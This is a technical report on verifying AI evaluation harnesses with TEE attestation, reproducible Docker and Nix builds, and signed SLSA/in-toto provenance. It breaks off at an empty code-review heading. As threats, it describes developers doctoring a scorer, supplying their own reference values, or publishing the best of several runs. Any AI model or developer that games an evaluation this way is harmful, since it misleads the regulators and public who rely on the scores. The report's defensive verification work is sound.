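# Reproducible builds and signed provenance for AI evaluation harnesses

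## Why a measured hash does not identify reviewed code

An evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to an AI model, runs any tools the model uses, and scores the answers. The model's developer often runs the harness, leaving outsiders with little more than the developer's word for the score. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can improve on this by isolating part of a computer in hardware, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory as long as the hardware's security holds. At launch, the hardware computes a hash of the software in the TEE and can sign it for others to check. The hash is useful to an outsider only if someone can trace it to source code that a reviewer has read. Two established tools for this are reproducible builds, which produce bit-for-bit identical output from the same source, tools and settings, and provenance statements, which are signed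 records of the source, builder and settings that produced a given file.

Suppose a developer runs an outside auditor's test in a TEE and publishes the score with the signed hash. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of such a system on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE product, and tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1 model in it. The signed record contains a hash of the software that the TEE started from, a field where that software writes the score, and a signature over both. The hardware signs whatever bytes the software puts in that field, without checking them.

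An outsider who verifies the signature therefore learns that one exact piece of software ran on genuine hardware and output a score of, say, 94 percent. The signature does not show that the software asked the model the auditor's questions. A program that only prints "94 percent" would get an equally valid signature. *The verification spectrum*, an undated online guide to TEE deployment, states that "A valid TDX quote for an unknown binary is still a valid TDX quote" (TDX is Intel's TEE technology, and a quote is its signed report). *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that the hardware's check also cannot detect a vulnerability or a backdoor in the software it covers. The hardware hashes a backdoor present at launch along with the rest of the software.

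### Hashes, measurements and the parties who compare them

SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called the file's digest. Changing a single byte gives an unrelated digest, and nobody has found two different files with the same one. A digest therefore identifies an exact file very reliably, but nobody can work out the file's contents from it. Developers usually distribute server programs as container images, which also have digests. A container image is a packaged file system, stored in layers, from which a computer runs a program.

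The measurement is the hash of the software loaded into a TEE. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues describe how the processor signs it with a key unique to the chip and certified by the chip's manufacturer. A GPU in confidential mode issues a separate report, which covers its firmware but not the harness. The reference value is the measurement that a checker expects to see.

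*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The attester, which is the TEE in the audit above, produces evidence about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, as a regulator might when deciding whether a model may go on sale. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the device's ability to sign. A reference value provider supplies values that help a verifier appraise evidence, and the definition of this role does not require it to supply source code with them. One organisation or person may hold several roles. A member of the public who downloads the signed record and checks it is both verifier and relying party. The architecture also has no rule against a developer running the attester and supplying the reference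 values.

The word "attestation" has two meanings here. In trusted computing, it means a measurement signed by the hardware. In software supply-chain security, it means any signed statement about a file, such as one about the command that built it. *Software attestations*, from SLSA, a project that grades how far people can trust build records, warns against confusing the two. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies the word to assurances about an AI model's fairness or robustness, on the same page that explains TEEs. "Hardware attestation" is the safer term for a signed measurement, and "provenance statement" for a signed account of a build. A hardware attestation identifies what ran, while a provenance statement records where a file came from. The signature on a provenance statement establishes who made it, but not whether it is true.

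### The example harness

This section uses a small example harness that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. It is a container image that holds the harness code at a fixed commit (a snapshot of the source repository, identified by a hash), the Python packages the code depends on, and a scorer that decides whether each answer counts as a refusal. The harness loads the 500 test prompts at run time rather than storing them in the image, so the auditor can keep them confidential and replace them without building a new image.

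The hardware takes its measurement at launch, so the measurement does not cover the prompts or the weights of the model under test. The harness has to hash the prompts and weights and put the hashes in the signed field beside the score. Those hashes are only as reliable as the harness code that computed them, which is another reason to identify that code.

If the developer publishes the image, outsiders can read some of its code, because Python programs ship as text. But the image also contains the Python interpreter, system libraries and the compiled parts of packages, all as machine code that few people can audit. Python can also run a cached, compiled copy of a file instead of the text beside it, and whoever made the image could have made the two differ. Reviewers read source code, so an outsider needs a way to link that source code to the image.

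### Four links from review to hardware

The whole path has four links:

1. The review link runs from the source that a reviewer read to a commit.
2. The build link runs from that commit to the image digest.
3. The measurement link runs from the image digest to the expected measurement, i.e. the reference value.
4. The launch link runs from the expected measurement to the one that the hardware reports.

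Let c be the commit, e everything else that goes into the build (packages, compiler, settings) and f the firmware and operating system that start before the container. The image digest is d = H(B(c, e)), where B is the build and H the hash function. The reference value is r = M(d, f), where M is the platform's measuring procedure. The verifier tests only whether the reported measurement m equals r. Neither c nor e appears in that test, so a verifier who received r from someone else instead of computing it has checked nothing about the source code.

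Different people could substitute code at each link. At the review link, the developer could show the reviewer a clean snapshot and build from a different one, or a maintainer could change the scorer the day after the review. Naming the reviewed branch or release does not prevent this because its owner can point the name at different code, whereas a commit hash stays fixed. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* therefore asks reviewers to sign and publish statements that identify exactly what they reviewed. Even without substitution, a reviewer who reads only the example harness's repository has probably skipped most of what will run, because the repository lists the packages it needs but does not contain their code.

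More parties can tamper with the build link than with any other. Whoever runs the build can add a file or swap the scorer. The operator of a package index can serve a different package from the one the reviewer saw, and an attacker who controls the compiler can alter the output without touching the source. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, the release archive contained a malicious file that was absent from the repository. *Attestable builds* (2025) notes that both the maintainer and the packager had the opportunity to tamper with the result.

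The measurement link depends on the cloud provider. When the TEE is a virtual machine, firmware starts first, then an operating system, and then the container. Birkholz and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which each stage measures the next before starting it, so the expected measurement depends on every stage. A provider that supplies closed firmware could start a different container and record the digest of the approved one. In *Transparency has value*, the engineer who blogs as deeglaze wrote that all cloud providers at the time put their own virtual firmware into confidential virtual machines, and argued that they must publish its source or let customers bring their own. According to *The verification spectrum*, outsiders can rebuild Amazon's firmware from source but not Google's or Microsoft's.

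At the launch link, the threat is a false or stale report. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues list physical attacks, firmware exploits and rogue certificates as ways to make a processor sign reports with arbitrary contents, in the worst case with an arbitrary code identity. The chip maker could do the same, and no method exists to confirm at scale that a chip matches its published design. Someone could also replay an old report. To prevent this, the verifier normally sends a fresh random number, which the hardware signs along with the measurement. Someone who reads a published score months later had no chance to send one, and many TEEs have no trusted clock, as Birkholz and colleagues observe. A published score therefore needs some other evidence of its date.

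### Who supplies the reference value

Malte Poll and Paul Meyer discussed the build link in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing: Why remote attestation is worthless without it*, a talk given in February 2024 at FOSDEM, a yearly open-source conference in Brussels. They note that reference values are opaque and usually come from a third party, with no way to audit their origin. A supplier could therefore build a malicious binary, compute its measurement and publish that as the reference value. When the TEE runs the binary, the hardware correctly reports the same measurement. The verifier accepts the match, which confirms only that the software is the supplier's own.

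According to the FOSDEM slides, a customer who distrusts the supplier and builds everything from source becomes the one remaining software vendor, whom everybody else has to trust. The speakers want any end user to be able to compute the reference value, which they write as referenceValues = f(sourceCode). In practice, closed components prevent this, and so do builds whose output differs each time because of timestamps and similar details.

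A hardware attestation has some value even when the reference value is opaque, so "worthless" goes too far. It stops a cloud operator from quietly replacing the harness, and it lets an outsider confirm that two models faced the same software. Paul Meyer also has an interest in the argument, since FOSDEM's speaker page for him (2024) gives his employer as Edgeless Systems, and two of the four projects that the slides present as good examples are the company's own. But the core of the argument does not depend on who makes it, and it applies closely to AI evaluations. The developer gains from a high score. If the developer also builds the image and publishes the reference value, a match between the measured hash and that value is no evidence against a doctored scorer. If the auditor builds the image, the developer can no longer doctor it, but the public has to trust the auditor instead.

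Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues raise a more serious objection about feasibility. They argue that a user who trusts no one cannot in practice download all the source, review it, recompile it and compare the digests, partly because review misses serious flaws for years and partly because cloud services change weekly, often in a hurry to fix a security hole. They propose instead a public ledger of all deployed code, so that auditors can trace any misbehaviour to whoever signed for it. One of them, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, now presents this as a product. His *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026) places "code transparency" as a further stage on top of confidential computing. The objection is weaker for an evaluation harness than for a chat service, because a score belongs to one fixed image that needs no urgent patches. A few competent people could rebuild that image once and publish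 what they found.

### Same image, same score, correct code

Even a successful rebuild shows only that the same source gives the same image, which is a narrower conclusion than the word "reproducible" may suggest to an experimental scientist. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party, given the same source code, build environment and instructions, can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that someone independent has reproduced. Until then, an outsider has only the publisher's assurance that the build can be reproduced.

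Even when the image is identical, a language model's score often changes between runs. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in one set-up with a TEE and two without, using 500 prompts per benchmark. Accuracy was 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent, a range of 20 answers in 500. The researchers attribute the differences to random sampling in the model's answers. An honest rerun of the example harness could therefore give a different score from the same image. A developer could also run the harness ten times and publish the best result with a valid hardware attestation.

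A matching digest also does not show that the code is correct. In the same experiment, the 51.4 percent figure rises to 57.4 percent if the scorer leaves out answers it could not parse, which implies about 52 such answers. Either rule is defensible, and a scorer with either rule could build reproducibly and run in a TEE. The example harness must similarly decide how to score empty or garbled answers. Counting them as refusals would make a model that merely malfunctions look better than it is, and only a person who reads the scorer would notice.

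### Three ways to close the build link

An outsider can rebuild the image from the commit and compare digests. This requires the full set of build tools, a deterministic build and, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), about as much computing power as the original build. Alternatively, a builder the outsider trusts can sign a provenance statement, and the outsider checks the signature instead of rebuilding the image. An attestable build runs inside a TEE, whose hardware signs the link between the source snapshot and the output.

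*Kettle* (2026) presents an attestable build system and describes the tradeoff as less work to check a build in return for more trust in the hardware. The builder is also identified by a measured hash, which, like the harness's, does not show that the code was reviewed. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore requires the builder to be open source and reproducible or, failing that, to have public binaries.

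## Rebuilding container images: two large tests from 2026

Rebuilding an image from its commit and comparing digests is the most direct way to confirm that the image was built from that commit, because it requires no trust in the original builder. Two studies from early 2026 measured how often this works with Docker, a popular tool for making container images. Docker follows a Dockerfile, a text file that specifies the base image, the packages to install and the code to copy in. Instructions that change files add layers to the image, and the image digest covers every layer and a configuration file. Few of the Dockerfiles in either study produced matching digests, but most of their developers had probably never aimed for this, and a Dockerfile written to be reproducible can do much better.

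### Two builds on one platform

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) drew a random sample of 2,000 from 19,262 GitHub repositories that had at least five stars and had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Solarin stratified the sample by star count so that a few famous projects would not dominate. An automated pipeline picked one Dockerfile per repository and tried to build it. The build succeeded for 1,123 repositories and failed for the other 877 because of build errors, inaccessible repositories or timeouts.

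The pipeline built each working Dockerfile twice from scratch, with the same tools on the same platform, and compared the two digests. Thirty pairs (2.7 percent) matched. For the rest, Solarin left the Dockerfile unchanged but set Docker to give every timestamp the date of the last commit. Another 209 pairs (18.6 percent) then matched. The remaining 884 (78.7 percent) matched under neither setting. Some would probably match after edits to the Dockerfile, which Solarin recommends but did not test across the sample.

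To find the causes, Solarin ran a comparison tool called diffoscope on pairs that still differed and grouped the differences. One report can fall under several causes:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 954 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and other file metadata | 954 | 100% |
| Formatting or file order | 745 | 78.1% |
| System logs | 413 | 43.3% |
| Caches and databases | 351 | 36.8% |
| Compiled files | 191 | 20.0% |
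| Application-specific files | 124 | 13.0% |
| Random data | 90 | 9.4% |
| Package-manager state | 53 | 5.6% |

The table covers 954 reports, 70 more than the 884 images that stayed different. The paper does not explain the gap, so the shares are best read as a rough ranking. The first row is the least informative, because a cause found in every report cannot explain why some images are harder to fix than others. The rows for logs, caches and compiled files are more useful, because a developer can remove these files by editing the Dockerfile.

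In the abstract, Solarin also blames "floating versions", instructions that install whichever version of a package is newest. The cause table has no row for these, and this design would rarely expose them because two builds run close together usually fetch the same version. Solarin acknowledges that two builds on one platform mainly capture differences that arise on a single host. The combined success rate of 21 percent is therefore probably too high for an outsider who rebuilds months later on another computer.

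### Rebuilding after almost two years

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tested something closer to that outsider's task. They collected 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023, along with the exact commit and settings of each. Less than two years later, they repeated the builds on their own hardware, and only 3,836 (72 percent) still produced an image. Missing base images explain just 43 of the failures.

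None of the rebuilt images had its original hash. This was inevitable because none of the GitHub workflows had fixed the timestamps, so every image recorded when Docker built it. The researchers also compared the images' contents, but many of the originals had disappeared from the registries (the servers that store images), which left 1,116 pairs of original and rebuilt images. In four pairs, every file had the same content in both images. In half of the pairs, more than 34.4 percent of the files differed.

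The researchers could also compare package versions in 1,096 pairs, and only 70 of these (6.4 percent) had identical versions throughout. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6 percent of the packages had changed version. Only 573 pairs contained the same set of packages, even ignoring versions. These differences matter for an evaluation even without malicious intent, because a new release of a text-parsing library could change which answers the scorer counts as refusals.

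In the formula d = H(B(c, e)), c is the commit and e is the build's other inputs. Solarin kept e almost constant and tested whether the build B gives the same output twice. Malka and colleagues kept c constant and let e change over almost two years. Their test is harder because the rebuilder has to recover the old packages and tools as well as run a deterministic build. Anyone who checks a published evaluation score faces the same difficulty.

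Malka and colleagues checked whether the Dockerfiles followed recommendations from the literature, such as fixing package versions and deleting temporary files. Compliance explained only about 5 percent of the variation in whether an image still built, and 27 percent of the variation in how many files matched. Docker's official images did better, with 106 of 121 (88 percent) still building.

These results did not surprise cen, a developer who replied to the study on the Reproducible Builds mailing list (*Paper on reproducible Docker images*, 2026). In cen's view, an image is reproducible only if someone designs its Dockerfile for that, and most developers do not consider it. This point fairly limits what the studies show about Docker's potential. But an auditor who receives an existing image should assume that nobody can rebuild it exactly unless its developer planned for that.

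### Making the example harness reproducible

A typical first Dockerfile for the example harness could look like this:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y libgomp1
COPY . /harness
RUN pip install -r /harness/requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "/harness/src/run.py"]
```

It starts from a Python base image, installs one system library with apt-get (Debian's package installer), copies in the repository and installs the Python packages with pip. Every line except the last can give a different result next month. A version designed for rebuilding is longer:

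```
FROM python:3.12-slim-bookworm@sha256:<digest of the base image>
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
ENV PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1
RUN --mount=type=bind,source=tools,target=/mnt \
    bash /mnt/repro-sources-list.sh && \
    apt-get update && \
    apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends libgomp1 && \
    rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/* /var/cache/apt/* \
           /var/cache/ldconfig/aux-cache /var/log/*
COPY --chown=0:0 --chmod=755 src/ /harness/src/
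RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --no-compile --only-binary=:all: \
    --require-hashes -r /harness/src/requirements.lock
CMD ["python", "/harness/src/run.py"]
```

**Base image.** The name `python:3.12-slim` is a tag, which its owner points at a new image whenever an update comes out. Adding a digest after the name, which developers call pinning, makes Docker accept only the image with that digest. *Build reproducibility*, from the documentation for Docker's build engine, BuildKit, describes how to keep pins in a separate policy file, which is useful to someone who cannot edit the Dockerfile.

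**System packages.** Debian's ordinary servers offer only current packages, so a build that pins a version number fails once the server drops that version. The script `repro-sources-list.sh`, in the repository's `tools` folder, instead points apt-get at Debian's public archive of dated snapshots, which keeps every package as it was on a given day. *The Arch Linux WSL image is now reproducible* (Candau, 2025) describes how Arch Linux, another distribution, uses the same method for one of its own images.

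**Python packages.** In the same mailing-list thread, kpcyrd (2026, *Paper on reproducible Docker images*) points out that a Dockerfile has no lockfile, a record of the exact version of everything it installs. Python's own tools can produce a lockfile that lists each package with its version and the SHA-256 hash of the permitted files. With `--require-hashes`, pip refuses anything outside the list, including unlisted dependencies. Dependencies are easy to overlook. Solarin's repaired Dockerfile, for example, pins the web framework Flask to version 3.0.0 but not the several packages Flask depends on. The option `--only-binary` prevents pip from compiling packages itself, which it may otherwise do with build tools that it downloads without checking their hashes.

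**Timestamps.** SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is an environment variable that gives build tools a fixed date to use instead of the current time. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* defines its value as the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to the last change of the source. For the harness, the natural choice is the time of the reviewed commit, which everyone can read from the repository. In Docker, the variable alone fixes the creation dates in the image's configuration. Fixing the dates of the files inside the image also requires `rewrite-timestamp=true`, which is off by default because rewriting the layers takes time. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH specification* describes the usual method, in which a tool replaces any later date with the fixed one and leaves earlier dates unchanged.

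**Logs, caches and compiled Python.** Rewriting timestamps changes the date attached to a file, but not a date written inside it. Dangerzone is a tool that opens suspicious documents inside a container. Its developers built a small image twice, about a minute apart, with both timestamp settings on (*Reproducing the reproducible images*, 2026). The digests differed because of five files: four installation logs and the system library loader's cache. The `rm` command in the longer Dockerfile deletes such files in the same instruction that creates them.

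Python's compiled copies of programs, saved as .pyc files, need similar treatment because by default they contain the modification time of the source file. The variable `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE` stops Python from saving these copies as it runs, and `--no-compile` stops pip from making them during installation. Having fewer compiled copies also leaves fewer places to hide code, but it makes programs start more slowly.

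The first Dockerfile copies the whole repository folder, including Git's internal records, which differ between two clones of the same commit. The second copies only the source folder and sets the owner and permissions explicitly, as cen recommends, so that those on the builder's disk cannot enter the image.

The Dockerfile is only part of the recipe, because the build tool also affects the digest. When Dangerzone's developers built their image with Podman, an alternative to Docker, the comparison ran to 847 lines, mostly because of file order. In February 2025, version 0.20.0 of BuildKit added one field to the image configuration, which was enough to change the digest. A nightly test rebuild caught the change and BuildKit's maintainers fixed it. The developer of the example harness should therefore publish the build commands and the exact BuildKit version along with the Dockerfile:

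```
git clone <repository> harness && cd harness && git checkout <commit>
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --pretty=%ct)
docker buildx create --use \
  --driver-opt image=moby/buildkit:v0.19.0@sha256:<digest of BuildKit>
docker buildx build --no-cache --platform linux/amd64 --provenance=false \
  --output type=docker,dest=harness.tar,rewrite-timestamp=true .
```

The option `--provenance=false` leaves out BuildKit's record of the build, which would differ from one run to the next. A developer can publish a signed provenance statement separately.

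Practitioners disagree about whether Docker is good enough for reproducible image builds. cen calls it "currently unusable" because it does not apply the fixed date everywhere, and prefers two other tools. However, Dangerzone's nightly test repeatedly produces the same digest with BuildKit. A public test that runs every night is better evidence than one developer's experience, but Dangerzone's test image is very simple. Someone would have to rebuild the example harness on another machine to know whether it is reproducible.

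Two identical local builds may not match the registry's copy. kpcyrd warns that registries rewrite an image's manifest, the file that lists its layers, when someone uploads it. cen reports pushing the same image to two registries and getting the same digest on both, so the problem may not affect everyone. A rebuilder can avoid relying on either account by comparing their build's digest with that of the image people download and run.

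### Finding the difference that remains

A mismatch between two digests doesn't show whether the cause is a log entry or a doctored scorer. Diffoscope, which the Reproducible Builds project maintains, looks for the cause by unpacking both image archives, then each layer, then any archives inside the layers. It compares the files inside using a method suited to each file's type, and produces a nested report whose innermost entries show the exact lines or bytes that differ.

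If the developer of the example harness forgot `--no-compile`, diffoscope would trace the difference from the image to the layer that pip created, then to a .pyc file, and finally to the modification time recorded inside it. A simpler tool called diffoci lists only the files that differ, which is often enough. In Solarin's sample, it identified .pyc files in an image with the Python package `requests`, and Dangerzone's developers used it to find their five files. An ordinary text comparison of those files then showed two log entries with different times, 09:58:37 and 09:59:38.

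For general software, it is often reasonable to ignore a harmless difference of this kind, and researchers have proposed standards that tolerate any difference someone can explain. This tolerance does not work well for an image that runs in a TEE, because even a harmless log entry makes the verifier's comparison fail, just as a backdoor would.

Diffoscope also has limits as an automated check. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran it on more than 86,000 packages that had failed to rebuild identically and searched the reports for four common causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8 percent of the packages, and all four causes together covered only 19.7 percent, so a person still has to read most of the reports. The other three causes included kernel versions and environment variables such as the number of processor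 cores, which two builds on one machine would share.

### Old packages and packages built from source

Pins are useful only as long as the pinned files exist. A study summarised in Reproducible Builds (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. Of these, 83 percent could be rebuilt, and 94 percent of those were still identical, so about 78 percent passed overall. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failed rebuilds. An auditor who wants a score to remain checkable should therefore save the base image, every package and the build tool, perhaps a few gigabytes in total, rather than rely on public servers to keep them.

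Even with saved inputs, a successful rebuild of the example harness shows only that the developer added the reviewed code to a particular base image and particular Python packages, not that the image and packages came from their own published source. Solarin rebuilt an official image for the programming language Go from its own Dockerfile and got a different digest. The layer of about 60 megabytes that holds Go's tools matched exactly, but two small layers differed by a few bytes of metadata.

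Some suppliers now offer base images that outsiders can rebuild. Red Hat (2026) describes this as a feature of Project Hummingbird, its catalogue of minimal images. In April, Candau announced one for Arch Linux (*Arch Linux now has a bit-for-bit reproducible Docker image*, 2026). The image omits the keys that the package manager uses to check signatures, so users must generate them before installing anything. Candau then set up weekly rebuilds with public results (*Rebuilder for Arch Linux images*, 2026). These rebuilds are a useful check for breakage, but they are not yet strong independent evidence because the same developer announced both the image and the rebuilds.

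Functional package managers, the best known of which are Nix and Guix, go further by describing how to build every package from source. They treat a package as a mathematical function of its inputs. Nix first turns a recipe into a derivation, a file that specifies the exact source code, compiler, libraries and build steps. It then runs the build in a sandbox that contains only those inputs, so the build cannot use anything else on the machine. Nix puts the output in a folder whose name includes a hash of the inputs. Because the name depends on the recipe and not on the result, two computers can have folders with the same name but different contents, so anyone checking a build has to hash the contents as well.

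Both tools can also produce ordinary container images without a Dockerfile. The developer of the example harness could describe the Python interpreter, the packages and the scorer in Nix, and an outsider could rebuild all of it from source. Developers who know only Docker would have to learn a new language, which is a real burden for a small evaluation team.

In measurements, Nix packages rebuilt far more reliably than Dockerfiles. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023 and compared them with the original builds. More than 99 percent still built at every date. The share that matched the originals exactly rose over time, ranging from 69 to 91 percent apart from a dip in 2020. For Python packages, that share rose from 28 percent in December 2017 to 98 percent in April 2023, but it fell to 6 percent in June 2020 after an update to pip changed how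 it compiled files. Debian, after a long effort, consistently reaches more than 95 percent on a smaller collection of packages. Malka and colleagues did not measure Guix, and their Nix figures may not apply to it.

A 98 percent match rate per package can mean a much lower rate for a whole image. If an image contained 60 Python packages and each had an independent 98.3 percent chance of matching, all of them would match only about 35 percent of the time. Real failures are not independent, so this is just an illustration, but it shows why a developer has to test the specific image. The study also took each package's dependencies and source code from Nix's official store of ready-made files, so it tested one step at a time, not a complete rebuild from scratch. The paper *Nix* (2026) prefers "repeatable" to "reproducible" because a Nix build reliably produces working software but not always the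 same bytes.

Outsiders can also share the work of rebuilding. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system in which independent builders sign and upload a hash of the contents of each Nix package they build. A test version has collected more than 150,000 reports. If several unrelated builders reported the same hash, a user could skip the rebuild. The user would have to trust that those builders are not colluding and rely on the central server that collects the reports. A similar system for evaluation harnesses would need only a few universities or auditors to rebuild each released image.

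### Closed GPU libraries

Some parts of an image have no public source to rebuild from. Software that runs models on NVIDIA's GPUs usually depends on the company's CUDA libraries, and NVIDIA distributes important ones, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and cuDNN for neural networks, only as compiled files. For example, the Dockerfile in Solarin's sample for llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models, starts from NVIDIA's CUDA image and identifies it by tag rather than digest.

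A developer can pin NVIDIA's closed-source files by hash like any others, and the finished image can then be reproducible bit for bit. This may give a false sense of security, because every rebuilder copies the same closed files into place. A matching digest shows that the developer did not alter NVIDIA's files, but it is not evidence of what those files do. Nix and Guix cannot improve on this, because they too have no source code to compile.

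The hash still has some value because NVIDIA supplies the same libraries to a very large number of customers, so an outsider can use it to check that the harness contains the generally distributed version. A backdoor aimed at one evaluation would then also have to be in everyone else's copy, which makes it riskier for the attacker. The outsider must still trust NVIDIA not to have made a serious mistake or planted a backdoor for everyone. Keeping copies also matters more here than for open software, because nobody can recreate an old version if NVIDIA withdraws it.

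The better solution is to keep the closed libraries out of the harness where possible. If the example harness's scorer uses ordinary rules, it needs no GPU, and the libraries can stay in a separate image that serves the model. That image could still alter the model's answers, but it would not contain the scorer. The separation fails if the scorer is itself a language model running on a GPU, a common design in evaluations, because the closed libraries are then used to compute the score.

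### Pinned versions and security updates

A pinned image also keeps its security holes. In their review of 60 publications, Malka and colleagues found that some authors recommend pinning the base image by digest, while others prefer a tag that receives updates automatically. Each recommendation suits its own goal, but an image cannot both update automatically and keep a constant digest.

The conflict is more serious when a harness lets the model run code, because a known vulnerability in a pinned package could give that code access to the scorer. Leaving such a harness unpatched to preserve its digest would undermine the score that the digest is meant to support. The example harness only reads text from a model and runs for a limited time, so an old library is a modest risk.

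A practical approach is to update images deliberately. The developer moves the snapshot date forward, regenerates the lockfile and commits both, which gives rebuilders a new digest to confirm. Automated tools can propose these changes regularly. Reviewers can focus on what changed in the lockfile, although a single new version number may represent thousands of changed lines of code. Smaller images reduce this work because they contain fewer packages to patch. Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's image registry, recommends minimal base images for security and reproducibility.

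Updates also make scores harder to compare. If one model was tested on the January image and another on the June image, a changed library could account for part of the difference in their scores. If the older model is still available, the developer can run it again on the June image and publish both results with their image digests.

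## Signed provenance for an evaluation image, with in-toto and SLSA

An outsider often cannot rebuild an evaluation image because the developer keeps the source private or an old package is no longer available. The outsider can then rely on a provenance statement instead, but has to trust that the signer recorded the build correctly.

Most of the rules come from two open projects, in-toto and SLSA. The in-toto project defines the format of the signed record, while SLSA defines what a build record must contain and how well the build platform (the service that runs the build) must protect it.

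### The layers of an in-toto record

An in-toto record has three layers, according to *Attestation format*, documentation from the security vendor Xygeni. The outermost layer, the envelope, holds the statement as encoded text, a label for the format of that text, and one or more signatures over both. Signing the label stops an attacker from passing off signed bytes in one format as a message in another.

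The envelope contains the statement, which identifies the record's subject (the file or files it is about) by digest. For the example harness, this is the image digest, so if someone attaches the record to a doctored image, the digests will not match. The record contains the image's digest, so it cannot be stored inside the image, but the developer can publish it anywhere else.

The predicate is the part of the statement that contains the claim. The maintainers of in-toto have vetted a set of predicate types for common uses, and anyone can propose another. They describe the framework as still under development. A verifier has to check the predicate type as well as the signature, because a validly signed vulnerability scan of an image is not evidence of how the image was built.

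### A provenance statement for the example harness

A shortened SLSA provenance statement for the example harness could look like this, with descriptions in angle brackets in place of long addresses and hashes:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "refusal-harness",
    "digest": {"sha256": "<image digest>"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA provenance, version 1>",
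  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<workflow build on the hosted platform>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "<harness repository>",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.0",
        "workflow": "build.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "<harness repository>",
         "digest": {"gitCommit": "<reviewed commit>"}},
        {"uri": "<Python base image>",
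         "digest": {"sha256": "<base image digest>"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "<hosted build platform>"}
    }
  }
}
```

The **build type** field identifies the kind of build. A verifier needs it to interpret the parameters, because the same parameter name could mean different things on two platforms.

**External parameters** are the choices that the person who started the build could make. In this build, they are the repository, the tag and the workflow file, which contains the build commands. The developer could instead list every command as a parameter, but SLSA advises against this because a verifier would then have to judge a new list of commands for each build. When the commands are in a repository file, a reviewer can read them along with the rest of the code.

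**Resolved dependencies** are the files that the platform fetched. The repository appears in both fields because the tag `v1.0` records what someone asked for, while the commit records what the tag pointed to at the time. At every level, SLSA requires only a best effort to make this list complete, and the one above omits the Python packages, for example. A verifier can still identify them if the reviewed commit contains a lockfile with hashes and the build rejects any package that doesn't match it.

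The **builder identity** names the platform that ran the build. SLSA defines the platform to include all the hardware, software, people and organisations that a user must trust for the build to run faithfully.

### Build levels 1 to 3

Anyone can write such a statement, so its value depends on who produced it and how. SLSA's Build track has three levels above zero:

| Level | What the platform must do | Threat it answers | What remains possible |
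|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatically produce a record of the build, signed or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted service that signs the record | Someone alters the image after the build | A user of the service may find a way to forge the record |
| 3 | Isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Someone tampers with the build while it runs | Whoever controls the platform can sign a false record |

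At level 1, the developer of the example harness could build on a laptop with a tool that generates the record automatically, and could edit the record afterwards. An outsider learns which commit the developer claims to have used, which helps with a rebuild but does not prevent dishonesty. At level 2, the developer would have to trick the hosted service to falsify the record. According to SLSA, this may be easy, and the level should mainly deter people who would face legal or financial risk if caught.

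Level 3 makes the trick much harder. The platform must give each build a fresh environment and prevent one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. It must also generate or check every provenance field except the output digest, which the build steps may supply. This exception changes little, because a build step could download a finished image from elsewhere and output it unchanged anyway. The provenance would then be accurate even if the image contained a doctored scorer. A reviewer therefore has to read the workflow file and the Dockerfile as carefully as the scorer.

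Level 3 does not require a reproducible build. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that did, and a later version may bring it back. For now, SLSA treats a verified reproducible build as one way to meet the requirements. Its stated reasons include that some builds are hard to make reproducible and that owners of closed source code would have to show it to several rebuilders.

Level 3 also requires trust in the build platform. SLSA states that the level does not cover compromise of the platform itself, such as by a malicious insider. This can create a conflict of interest in AI evaluations, because some build platforms belong to companies that develop AI models. SLSA's examples of hosted platforms include GitHub Actions, which Microsoft owns, and Google Cloud Build. If Google built a harness on its own platform to test its own model, the level 3 provenance statement would come from the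 company that gains from a high score. An outside auditor could avoid this problem by choosing a platform that the model's developer does not own.

A developer can also connect their own machine to a hosted service. If that machine helps produce the provenance, SLSA applies the level's requirements to the machine too. A verifier should therefore check where the build ran before accepting a claim of level 3.

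An image's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. The example harness could reach level 3 even if half its Python packages had no provenance. The rule is meant to let projects make progress without waiting for their suppliers, which is sensible, but it means that "level 3" describes only the build of the image itself.

### Evidence of code review

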